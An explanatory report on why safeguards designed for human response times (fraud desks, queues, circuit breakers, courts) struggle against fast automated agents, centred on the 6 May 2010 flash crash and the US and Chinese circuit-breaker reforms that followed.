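# Human-Speed Institutions and Machine-Speed Agents: Safeguards in Finance, Security, Regulation and Law

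## What it means for a safeguard to be built for human speed

A safeguard is a rule, procedure or body meant to prevent, stop or repair harm. Examples include a bank's fraud desk, a court that can order a company to stop what it is doing, and the rule in many offices that a second person must sign a large cheque. People designed most safeguards when there were only other people to govern, so they seldom wrote down what they assumed about those people.

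Software now does much of what these safeguards cover. A machine-speed agent is any software, AI or not, that acts faster or in greater volume than the people overseeing it can follow. Many stock-trading programs are examples, and the best-known case of what can go wrong is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within one afternoon. AI agents, which are newer, carry out a chain of actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. They can send emails, buy goods, write code and file documents as well as trade shares. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), a work of legal theory, argues that lawmakers did not write current laws with such speed and scale in mind, so an agent could obey all of them and still harm society. How likely this is for any particular safeguard depends on the assumptions behind it.

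### Four assumptions

Safeguards built for human speed assume, most obviously, that someone has time to notice a problem and act. For example, a cardholder sees a strange payment on her phone and calls the bank, which blocks the card. The response time is the time from the start of a harmful process to the first action that limits it. Here it might be twenty minutes, which is fast enough against a thief who has to walk from shop to shop.

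A safeguard that relies on a person to respond can act no faster than that person can. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a study of abrupt price moves in financial markets, describes moves that lasted 25 milliseconds. It compares this with the time a chess grandmaster needs to realise that her king is in checkmate, which is about 650 milliseconds, or 26 times as long. The study also reports that the character of these moves changes once they are shorter than human reaction times, and proposes that below that point machines alone set the price. This proposal is suggestive at best, because it rests largely on two timescales happening to match. Whether or not it is correct, a person cannot intervene in an event that ends before she perceives it.

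Institutions also add delay on purpose. United Nations University's *The Politics of Speed*, an April 2026 opinion piece about AI in armed conflict, points out that diplomacy, law and democratic oversight are slow by design, so that people can weigh consequences and build legitimacy. Speeding everything up is therefore a poor general remedy, since a court that ruled in a second would give the parties no hearing.

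Safeguards also rely on effort to limit how many actions they must handle. Suppose a manager advertises a job. Anyone may apply, but a decent application takes an evening to write, so perhaps forty people do, and the manager can read forty. Effort, cost or delay that keeps numbers down without a rule is usually called friction. If every job-seeker has an AI agent that writes a tailored application in seconds, that friction disappears, but the manager has no more time to read than before. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) expect agents to cut search and transaction costs substantially, which normally helps a market. They also ask whether agents searching on people's behalf could cause enough congestion to cancel the gain, but they leave the question open and offer no measurements.

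Variety among people also matters, because independent errors mostly cancel. Among 10,000 households that shop at a supermarket, some buy a litre of milk too many and others a litre too few. If each household is typically off by one litre and the errors are independent, the typical error in the total is only 100 litres (one litre times the square root of 10,000). If the households instead use shopping assistants built on the same AI model, the assistants tend to misjudge in the same direction. With a correlation of just 0.25 between any two households' errors, the typical error in the total is about 5,000 litres. Adding more households no longer helps much, because the shared part of the error never averages out. Behaviour is correlated in this way when many agents do the same thing at once because they share a model, data or goal. According to Hadfield and Koh, market prices remain informative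 despite AI shoppers' mistakes if each shopper is small relative to the market and the mistakes are independent and average zero. A bias towards one marketplace, or a third party manipulating the assistants, would break these conditions.

Finally, safeguards depend on there being an identifiable person behind each act. A speed camera works because a number plate leads to a registered keeper, who gets the fine. Software complicates this, but existing law can still work when it is clear whose software it is, as it was in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument.

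Assigning legal responsibility is harder when an agent arrives from outside and its owner is unknown, or when agents from several companies act together. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "legal attribution gap". It argues that current technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and that someone gave it access to a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or under what legal authority it acted. Courts can try to work that out afterwards, but slowly, and from evidence scattered across several companies' systems. Blycha and colleagues have a reason to describe the gap as wide, because they are proposing a registry and legal architecture to fill it, but their distinction between technical permission and legal responsibility is valid regardless of the proposal.

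### Two calculations

How much does a slow response cost? As a first approximation:

Loss ≈ actions per second × loss per action × response time

Suppose a clerk at a refund counter misreads a new policy and pays out $50 too much on every refund. She handles one refund every two minutes. By the time her supervisor notices half an hour later, the clerk has made 15 bad refunds and the shop has lost $750. If a program that issues 20 refunds a second makes the same mistake, and the supervisor takes just as long to notice, it makes 36,000 bad refunds and the shop loses $1.8 million. To hold that loss to $750, she would have to stop the program within three quarters of a second, and the chess grandmaster would need most of that time to realize that something was wrong.

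The formula assumes a steady rate, an equal loss each time, and a response that ends the harm. Real losses can be smaller or larger than it predicts. The loss cannot exceed what is in the account, and the shop may get some of the money back. But a harm that spreads from one system to the next grows at an increasing rate. The response may also fail. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, doubts that two traditional tools, the kill switch and the rollback, will always be effective on AI agents. A kill switch stops an automated system's activity at once, and a rollback returns a system to an earlier state. If the kill switch fails, the response time continues until somebody finds another way to stop the harm.

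Another option is to slow the refund program down by putting a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an automated action before it takes effect. This would bring the program back to roughly the clerk's pace, but it would also remove most of the reason for having it. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that effective oversight of agents can be burdensome enough to undermine the autonomy that makes them worth deploying.

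The other calculation concerns capacity, the number of cases an institution can handle properly in a given time. Picture an office that can clear 100 cases a day. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a case spends there, waiting and handling together, is:

Average time in days = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

At 90 arrivals a day, the average time is 1/10, or 0.1 day. At 99 arrivals, it is 1/1, or a full day. A 10% rise in arrivals has made the average time ten times longer, which is why an office can seem healthy until shortly before it falls behind. At 150 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies, because the backlog grows by 50 cases a day and there is no stable average.

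A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If the office can handle 100 cases a day and receives 150, it has 1,500 unfinished cases after 30 days. If arrivals then fall back to 90 a day, it can clear only 10 cases of the backlog each day, so clearing it all takes another 150 days.

The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and independently of each other, that a single server handles them one at a time, in order, that handling times also vary at random, and that nobody gives up and leaves. Its result is a long-run average. An office with several clerks needs a longer formula, but waits still rise steeply as arrivals approach capacity. Independence is the assumption to watch. If a thousand agents file in the same minute because they all reacted to the same news, waits will be worse than the formula predicts, even when the daily total looks manageable.

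The two calculations combine when a safeguard starts with a complaint or a report, because the response time then includes time in the queue. Suppose the office handles fraud reports, and machine-written junk raises the number it receives from 90 a day to 99. Genuine victims then wait ten times as long, and by the first formula a fraud that continues until the office acts costs up to ten times as much.

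### Selected competence and mismatch

Institutions that handle people well mostly got that way because generations of people kept what worked in past conditions and dropped what failed, rather than by calculation. Ability that develops this way, or through natural selection, is selected competence. It can be very good without anyone understanding why it works or which conditions it depends on. Mismatch is the failure of selected competence when conditions differ from those in which it was selected. Biologists know many cases, such as insects that fly to electric lights and seabirds that eat floating plastic. Søgaard Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of the polycrisis*, extend the idea to whole societies, whose practices can start out useful and become harmful. They add that people, unlike seabirds, can reflect and look ahead, so the analogy is loose. Whether mismatch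 applies generally to institutions that deal with machines is disputed.

Cowbirds show the mechanism clearly. In *Speed kills*, DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues (2015) put captive brown-headed cowbirds in a chamber, in groups of three, and played them video of a pickup truck driving straight at them at apparent speeds of 60 to 360 km/h. The birds fled when the truck was a median of 28 metres away, and they did not flee from further off when it came faster. In a separate test, cowbirds needed 0.80 seconds to travel the width of a road lane. A truck 28 metres away leaves the bird 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h, which is more than enough, but only 0.80 seconds at 126 km/h. Consistent with this, the birds generally fled too late once the truck exceeded 120 km/h. Although this experiment used video, earlier outdoor trials with a real vehicle had produced similar distances, about 36 metres.

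Keeping a fixed distance may work well against predators, which are slower than trucks. In an earlier field experiment, DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Vehicle Speed on Flight Initiation by Turkey Vultures*, drove a real truck at vultures feeding on carcasses in the road. The vultures fled from 1.85 times as far away at 90 km/h as at 30 km/h. But the truck was going three times as fast, so they had over a third less time to escape, and near collisions rose from 4% of approaches to 17% (one approach and four, so the percentages are rough). Guenin, Pakula and colleagues (2024), in *Inefficacy of mallard flight responses to approaching vehicles*, found that mallards let a faster truck come closer before they moved. They also list animals, among them Thomson's gazelles and desert iguanas, that flee when a threat is a fixed time away, and so flee from farther away when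 it approaches faster. A thirty-day notice period is closer to the cowbird's fixed distance, because its length stays the same and the protection it gives depends on how much can happen in thirty days.

Maine's fisheries provide an institutional example. Co-management, in which fishers share in decisions with the state, works reasonably well there for lobster, but the sea urchins harvested by fishers from the same communities collapsed. *Competition, cooperation, and learning in the marine commons*, by Johnson, Wilson and colleagues, traces the collapse. Japanese demand reached Maine in 1987, and fishers landed 1.4 million pounds of urchins that year. Landings peaked at about 42 million pounds in 1993 and were down to 1.45 million by 2009. The state first required a special permit in 1992 and stopped issuing new licences in 1994, and a co-management council followed in 1996. The response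 time was therefore five years to the first permit and seven to the first real limit on the number of fishers, which came after landings had peaked.

This failure can be explained by a mismatch of speed or a mismatch of scale, which could both be true but call for different repairs. In *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006) argue that exploitation can deplete marine stocks faster than agencies can respond. Johnson and colleagues, who interviewed a handful of experienced fishers, a buyer and two government scientists, blame the scale of management. Urchins live and recover on individual rocky ledges, but the state managed the coast in two large zones, so any one ledge remained open to whoever got there first. If they are right, a faster council with the same two zones would also have failed.

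### Three ways to fail

A safeguard may act too late against machine-speed agents. The supervisor at the refund counter takes the right action, which would have been enough half an hour earlier. The loss formula describes this failure, and the remedies are to respond faster or to slow the agents' actions.

A safeguard may also be overloaded. Staff could handle each case properly on its own, but cases arrive faster than they can process them, so the queue grows or they start to skim. Adding capacity helps, and so does restoring some friction, for instance with a small fee. Overload often looks like lateness from outside, because a fraud victim waiting on an overloaded fraud desk knows only that nobody called back. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the desk would have acted in time on a quiet day.

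A safeguard can also work exactly as designed and make matters worse. DeVault and colleagues mention turtles that withdraw into their shells while still on the road. However quickly a turtle does this, it stays in the path of cars. A bank's rule of locking an account after five wrong passwords can fail in the same way. The rule stops a thief who is guessing one customer's password, and a customer who forgets a password only has to phone the bank. But a program that enters five wrong passwords for every customer can lock all of them out in an afternoon without breaking into any account. A quicker lock would shut customers out sooner, and extra staff could only reopen accounts for the program to lock again, so the bank has to change what triggers the lock.

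## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The market had several safeguards against such a fall. A five-second automatic pause in the futures market seems to have worked. The fall did not trigger the best-known safeguard, a halt of the whole stock market. Some smaller safeguards may have deepened the fall by working as designed.

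The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written jointly by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares.

### The traders and what they traded

A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The E-Mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The two sides settle in cash rather than shares, at $50 for each point the index moves. On 6 May, one contract represented about $55,000 of shares. A fund that owns shares can hedge against a fall by selling E-Minis, because it then gains on the futures roughly what it loses on the shares. Hedging this way is much quicker than selling hundreds of different shares.

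Anyone who wants to sell at once needs someone willing to buy at once. Market makers fill that role. They offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and they earn the difference, as a currency kiosk does. A market is liquid if people can trade a lot without moving the price much, which depends on how many such offers are waiting.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and hold almost nothing at the end of the day. Many of them act as market makers, but they buy only small amounts and resell quickly. According to the CFTC and SEC report, the high-frequency traders in the E-Mini usually held no more than three or four thousand contracts between them, far fewer than the 75,000 that a single customer wanted to sell on 6 May.

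### Thirteen minutes in the futures market

By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was already down about 2.5%, mostly because of news about Greek government debt. Orders waiting to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion early that morning to $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge. It used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The company had made one sale of at least this size in the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with several algorithms that adjusted for price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

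High-frequency traders and other market makers bought many of the first contracts. The high-frequency traders built up about 3,300, close to their usual limit. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, and the E-Mini lost about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, also bought E-Minis and sold the equivalent shares, which carried the fall into the stock market.

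It then lost another 1.7% in about 15 seconds. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves, which the report calls a "hot-potato" effect. Orders waiting to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

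At 2:45:28, Stop Logic, a program at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The program guards against chains of stop-loss orders. A stop-loss order becomes an order to sell once the price drops to a level the investor chose in advance. That sale can push the price down to the next investor's level, and so on. As the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) expl,ains, Stop Logic pauses trading when the waiting stop-loss orders would carry the price outside a set range, which for the E-Mini was six points in either direction. According to the IFM (2011), a training body for the futures industry, traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through.

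When trading resumed at 2:45:33, the price steadied and soon began to rise. A speaker at a CFTC advisory committee meeting called the pause critical to stopping the cascade (CFTC, 2011). The timing supports this, since the E-Mini reached its low for the day just as the pause began. But this is only one case, and some buyers might have returned without the pause after a fall of 5% in under five minutes. The five-second pause also gave people very little time to reassess the market, so programs probably placed many of the new orders.

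The response came about thirteen and a half minutes after the sale began, and about four and a half minutes after the steepest fall began.

### How a volume target feeds on itself

Selling 9% of recent volume is a sensible rule on most days. Heavy trading usually means many people want to buy, so a seller can sell more without pushing the price down. The blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the rule failed on 6 May because the selling itself raised the volume, which made the algorithm sell faster.

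The strength of this feedback depends on what the buyers do next. Suppose everyone else trades 10,000 contracts a minute, so the algorithm starts by selling 900. If the buyers keep those contracts, total volume rises to 10,900, the algorithm sells 981 in the next minute, and its sales level off at about 989 a minute.

Now suppose that fast traders resell each contract so quickly that it changes hands six times within the minute. The algorithm's 900 contracts then add 5,400 to the volume, for a total of 15,400. In the next minute it sells 1,386, in the one after that 1,648, and it eventually settles at about 1,957. It has doubled its pace although nobody wants to own more contracts than before. In general:

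Contracts sold per minute = 0.09 × other volume ÷ (1 − 0.09 × times each contract changes hands)

Once each contract changes hands more than 11 times, the formula no longer applies, because the pace of selling never settles. At 12 times, the increase from one minute to the next grows by 8% a minute until the order is finished. The example is invented and assumes that other trading stays constant, but the real figures show how misleading volume had become. High-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts in those few seconds, which raised the algorithm's target by about 2,400, although they had bought a net total of only about 200.

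The algorithm did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes before the pause, or 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 in roughly the next six minutes, or 6,700 a minute. But it sold fastest while the price was rising, so feedback in the algorithm can't be the whole explanation for the crash. The number of buyers must have mattered at least as much.

### From futures to single shares

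The recovery in futures did not immediately help the stock market. Most shares fell with the index. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price, according to the preliminary report by the CFTC and SEC. The others fell further, and some traded at one cent, including shares of Accenture, a large consulting company, which had cost about $40 earlier that day.

A price of one cent was possible because of stub quotes. Market makers on US exchanges had to keep quoting prices to buy and sell. One who did not want to trade could meet this obligation with a stub quote, an offer to buy at a cent or sell at $100,000, which nobody was expected to accept. Many investors use market orders, which are instructions to trade at the best price available. Once the serious offers had gone, that price was the stub quote.

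The serious offers disappeared partly because of the trading firms' own safeguards. Many firms told the CFTC and SEC that their systems had paused automatically when prices moved past preset limits. Staff then had to check whether the data were correct and how much risk the firm was carrying, and some feared that there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Each pause was prudent for the individual firm, but so many firms paused at about the same time that sellers were left with few buyers. Such correlated behaviour makes a market fragile. Other firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and they had the capacity to follow only some of their usual shares.

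The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also had a brake, called "liquidity replenishment points", which slowed trading in a share after a sharp move so that more buyers could arrive. But the same shares also traded on other exchanges that did not slow down, where orders could meet fewer buyers. In their preliminary report, the CFTC and SEC wrote that some people thought the brake had drained buyers from the market, while others thought it had gathered buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

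Another rule, called self-help, allowed an exchange to stop sending orders to a rival that repeatedly took more than a second to reply. Shortly before 2:40 p.m., two exchanges used it against NYSE Arca, the main exchange for almost all exchange-traded funds (baskets of investments that trade like a single share). These funds made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. The preliminary report presents a link between the use of self-help and the funds' large share of these falls only as a hypothesis. It also lists other possible reasons, such as the funds' popularity with investors who wanted to sell a broad mix of shares quickly.

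After the market closed, the exchanges and FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, used existing rules on "clearly erroneous" trades to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 p.m. price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. If a share had cost $40 at 2:40, a sale at $15.90 was cancelled, but a sale at $16.10 stood, and the seller lost almost 60%.

Nobody trading during the crash could know where the exchanges would draw this line. If a firm bought the share at $15 to steady the market and resold it at $30, the exchanges would cancel the purchase but not the sale, and the firm would owe a share it no longer had. Firms told the two agencies that they considered this risk, among other things, before they resumed trading. Cancelling trades was meant to repair harm afterwards, but the prospect of it gave firms a reason not to buy during the crash, when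 buyers were most needed.

### Why the circuit breakers did not trip

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts or limits trading automatically when prices move past a set threshold. US exchanges adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in a single day in October 1987. The halts were meant to give people time to take in the news, find buyers and arrange credit. Before 2010 the breakers had halted the market on only one day, 27 October 1997, when they tripped twice. The thresholds were then set in points, which had become small relative to the index as it rose, and the exchanges replaced them the next year with falls of 10%, 20% and 30%.

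The trading-halt rules in force on 6 May 2010 measured the Dow's fall from the previous day's close. A 10% fall halted trading for an hour if it came before 2 p.m. and for half an hour if it came between 2 and 2:30 p.m., but it did not halt trading after 2:30 p.m. A 20% fall after 2 p.m., or a 30% fall at any time, closed the market for the rest of the day.

According to SEC slides (2010), the Dow was down 9.16% at its lowest, between 2:45 and 2:47 p.m., just short of the first threshold for halting trading. Even reaching that threshold would not have halted trading so late in the afternoon. Only a 20% fall would have done so, and the market would then have stayed closed until morning, leaving the crash's prices in place overnight.

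The more basic problem was that the breakers responded to the size of the market's fall since the previous day, regardless of its speed. A 9% fall over the course of a day had the same effect on them as one that mostly happened in a quarter of an hour. They were also tied to an index of 30 companies that did not include Accenture, so its share price could drop to a cent without affecting them. Regulators later addressed this second gap by adopting trading halts for single shares.

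### Explaining the crash

The steepest part of the crash lasted about four and a half minutes. The preliminary report came out 12 days later, on 18 May, and the full report on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The wait for the full report was about 47,000 times as long as the steepest part of the crash. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the committee that advised the two agencies published its recommendations on 18 February 2011, more than nine months after the crash.

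The volume of data was part of the reason. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that the SEC had analysed trades in over 19 billion shares and, for every millisecond of the day, the best prices quoted on each exchange for more than 7,800 securities. The CFTC and SEC also blamed how the data reached them. Trading took place in microseconds, yet the process for collecting records from exchanges and firms was "neither standardized nor fully automated", and staff had to check what they received.

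The delay in explaining the crash mattered because regulators needed to know the cause to prevent another one. A quicker report would not have saved anyone money on 6 May, since prices had recovered long before any report appeared. An early rumour blamed a trader's typing error, which would have called for a check on order sizes, but the preliminary report found no evidence of such an error. Regulators approved the first trading halts for single shares in June, before the full explanation was available.

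### The dispute over causes

CME objected to the official report's emphasis on a single sale, pointing out that its 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the E-Minis traded that day and that the algorithm sold more than half of them after the price began to recover. But the sale's share of the day's trading is a poor measure of its importance, because so much of that trading was fast traders buying and reselling. It is better to compare the sale with the gap between net selling by investors who wanted to get out and net buying by investors who wanted to get in. The CFTC and SEC found that between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. the first group sold over 80,000 contracts net and the second bought about 50,000, a gap of about 30,000. The algorithm sold 35,000 contracts in that period, so without it there would have been no gap if other investors had behaved in the same way, though nobody can tell whether they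 would have.

Some critics also doubted that the algorithm had ignored price. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, replied in *Flash Gordon*, a statement on the CFTC's website, that the agency knew how the algorithm worked and that the algorithm had not adjusted to price changes. But in *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) wrote that there was "no one culprit" and mentioned the European news and the shortage of buyers earlier that afternoon.

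Four economists studied the part high-frequency traders played, using records of all E-Mini trades on 6 May and the three days before, including which account made each one. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. The emphasis of their conclusion changed over the years. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) wrote that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse by the way they responded to the selling. In a 2014 version, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote more specifically that the traders had contributed "by demanding immediacy ahead of other market participants", meaning that when the price was about to drop, they took the last good offers before slower traders could reach them. The abstract of the version that a journal accepted leads with a different finding, that the traders' pattern did not change when prices fell.

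These statements are compatible, because taking the last good offers costs slower traders a little on an ordinary day but can speed up a fall when few buyers are left. The habit is like that of the cowbirds, which fled at the same distance however fast the truck was coming. On this reading, it is hard to accuse the faster traders of panicking, since they seem to have done much what they did every day.

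The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on how trading was split among venues. Arbitrageurs normally link these venues, so a seller in one can in effect reach buyers in all of them. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, they argue that these links broke, leaving sellers dependent on the few buyers in one venue. In INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, they report that prices in different venues drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first also crashed first. They call their evidence "suggestive", which seems right, because fear among arbitrageurs could have caused both the broken links and the crash. If they are correct, the fund company that sold the 75,000 contracts was itself a victim, because it received much worse prices than it would have in a connected market. Their explanation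 also favours halting trading everywhere at once over slowing it down in one venue.

US authorities offered a further explanation in April 2015, almost five years after the crash, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. His program kept large orders to sell E-Minis slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so that hardly anyone could accept them. On 6 May these orders were worth up to about $200 million and made up at least a fifth of all visible sell orders. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home confinement.

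His plea establishes that he spoofed the market, but he very probably did not cause the crash. By the authorities' own account, he switched the program off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He had also used it on many other days without a crash. His orders may well have discouraged some buyers earlier in the afternoon, when the market was already thin. If they did, the official report missed a contributing cause, because it does not mention him.

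### Price moves too short for people

The physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched for price moves too short for a person to see, unlike the falls of 6 May, which were visible to anyone watching a screen. Their study, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, appeared in a journal in 2013 as *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*. They counted a move if a share's price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within one and a half seconds. Between January 2006 and February 2011 they found 18,520 of these moves in US shares, or about 14 every trading day.

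The ten companies with the most of these moves were all major banks, and the study presents this as a hint of a connection with the financial crisis of those years. The inference is weak because bank shares were unusually volatile during the crisis and would probably have topped many such lists.

A more serious objection is that single large orders may have caused many of the 18,520 moves, which Johnson and his colleagues attribute to many programs interacting. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) examined similar events in four especially volatile months and attributed most of them to the rules for routing orders. US exchanges must normally pass an order on if another exchange shows a better price. A trader can avoid this delay with an "intermarket sweep order", which tells the exchange to trade immediately because the trader has already sent orders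 to the exchanges with better prices. The exchange then fills the order from its own list of offers, at worse and worse prices if necessary. If the list is thin, one large order can use up ten prices in a few milliseconds and so meet Johnson's definition on its own.

If that explanation is right, many of these moves began with one impatient trader, who may have been a person, and the count is weak evidence about programs reacting to each other. The remedies also differ. Changing the rules for sweep orders would prevent many of the moves that Golub and his colleagues describe, but moves caused by programs reacting to each other would need limits that act at the programs' own speed.

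## Circuit breakers since 2010 and how they have performed

The US circuit breakers in force during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 depended only on how far the whole market had fallen since the previous day. The SEC approved two replacements on 31 May 2012, 756 days later. Limit up-limit down restricts how quickly the price of a single share can move, and a revised market-wide halt stops all trading after a smaller fall than before.

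Serious tests of circuit breakers have been rare. The single-share limits worked poorly one morning in August 2015, and the market-wide halt stopped trading four times in March 2020. Useful comparisons come from China, where the regulator withdrew a new breaker after four trading days in January 2016, and from the crypto market, which crashed in October 2025 without a common halt.

### A moving limit for each share

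From June 2010, exchanges paused trading in a share if its price moved too far. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee had proposed a short "limit state" before any pause, so that trading could continue if buyers appeared. The exchanges filed a plan for such a system in April 2011, and the SEC made it permanent in April 2019.

The *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) of the LULD Operating Committee, the group of exchanges that runs the system, explains the current rules. Each share has a reference price, which is the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. Shares in most large companies can't trade more than 5% above or below that price. For most smaller companies the limit is 10%. Shares that cost $3 or less have wider limits, and the 5% limit doubles in the last 25 minutes of the trading day.

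If a large company's shares have a reference price of $25, they can trade only between $23.75 and $26.25. If a wave of selling pushes the lowest asking price down to $23.75, the shares enter a limit state, which lasts up to 15 seconds. Normal trading resumes if buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75 or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise, the exchange that lists the shares declares a five-minute pause on every exchange, then holds an auction to find a new price.

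Fifteen seconds is enough time for a trading program to respond, but a person could do little more than read the screen. The pause gives people some time too. The limits also prevent trades like the strangest ones in the 2010 flash crash, when Accenture's shares fell from about $40 to one cent. A large company's share with a reference price of $40 now cannot trade below $38 for most of the day.

The limits move with the price, so a share can fall slowly without reaching them. If the reference price drops to $24, the lower limit drops to $22.80. The reference price is a five-minute average, so during a steady fall it is about where the share traded two and a half minutes earlier. A share that loses 1% a minute is therefore only about 2.5% below its reference price, and it would have to fall at nearly 2% a minute to reach the limit. In principle, a share could lose 45% in an hour at 1% a minute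 without a single pause under this rule. The old market-wide breakers had roughly the opposite weakness, because they could miss a fast fall.

In 2025 there were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses per trading day. Only 11% of limit states led to pauses, so most ended within 15 seconds. The committee saw no need to adjust the limits. But these counts are not enough to determine whether prices would have recovered as quickly without the rule. An earlier study by SEC economists suggested that the system had not reduced the number of "clearly erroneous" trades, the kind that exchanges cancelled by the thousand after the flash crash.

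### Halts for the whole market

The market-wide halt is now based on the S&P 500 instead of the Dow's 30 companies. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading in all shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies from 3:25 p.m. onwards. A fall of 20% closes the market for the day, whatever the time. Unlike the rules of 2010, these would probably have halted the market during the flash crash, but only once prices were near their lowest.

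The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes how the thresholds have risen and fallen since 1988. The original two equalled falls of about 12% and 19%, but by October 1997 a fall of only 4.5% was enough to stop trading. The industry decided that this was too low and raised the first threshold to 10%, which it came to consider too high after 2010.

Each of these later revisions followed a single bad day in the market. Experience has improved the rules, but regulators have had little of it to learn from, because the S&P 500 has fallen 7% or more within a day only 16 times since 1962. They were cautious about relying on so little experience, and the current rules remained a trial until 16 March 2022, when the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) made them permanent at the NYSE, almost twelve years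 after the flash crash.

### 24 August 2015

On the morning of Monday 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after worries about China's economy set off selling around the world. Novick, De Jesus and colleagues (2015), in *US Equity Market Structure*, called that day the first true opportunity to assess the reforms that followed the flash crash. They worked for BlackRock, a large provider of exchange-traded funds, and these funds fared badly that morning.

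The single-share limits caused more than 1,000 trading halts in 327 exchange-traded products, most of them funds, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* cited an estimate that these halts were about 85% of all halts that day. The SEC's chair, Mary Jo White, said some of the products also seemed to have traded at sharp discounts to the value of their holdings.

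Normally such discounts are small, because arbitrageurs remove them. If a fund holds shares worth $100 and its own price falls to $98, an arbitrageur can buy the fund and sell the shares. But she needs to know what the shares are worth and be able to trade both the fund and the shares. If some of the shares have not opened yet, or the fund keeps halting, she may well stay out, and the discount can grow.

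A limit can also slow the recovery. Suppose panic selling takes the same fund to $80, where trading pauses and then reopens. With a 5% limit, the fund can trade only between $76 and $84. Buyers willing to pay $95 cannot trade above $84, and their orders can cause another pause.

It is hard to say how much of the mispricing the halts caused, since large price moves trigger halts and the two would appear together anyway. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility*, a staff study of the day published that December, found several causes, including market orders that added to an excess of selling. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported that the study also found that the exchanges' opening procedures and trading rules made matters worse.

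Some exchanges then changed how they reopen a paused share. If the auction would produce a price too far from the last one, they extend the auction and allow a wider range of prices, so that more buyers can arrive. By March 2020, NYSE Arca and Cboe BZX did this for funds and Nasdaq did not. The MWCB Working Group found that after the market-wide halts that month, funds without the extension were more likely to pause again within five minutes and within half an hour. The exchanges list different funds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extension, but the result is consistent with the extension helping.

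The same morning exposed a weakness in the market-wide halt, which can come late if the index that triggers it is out of date. The S&P 500 fell at most 5.3%, short of the 7% that triggers a halt, while the largest fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. Part of the gap probably arose because the index used prices from each share's main exchange, where many shares had not yet opened. The company that calculates the index later switched to prices from all exchanges.

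### China's breaker and the magnet effect

China introduced a market-wide breaker at the start of 2016. A fall of 5% in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index's loss reached 5% in the early afternoon, then 7% about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January the index hit both thresholds within half an hour of the opening, the second only a minute or two after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

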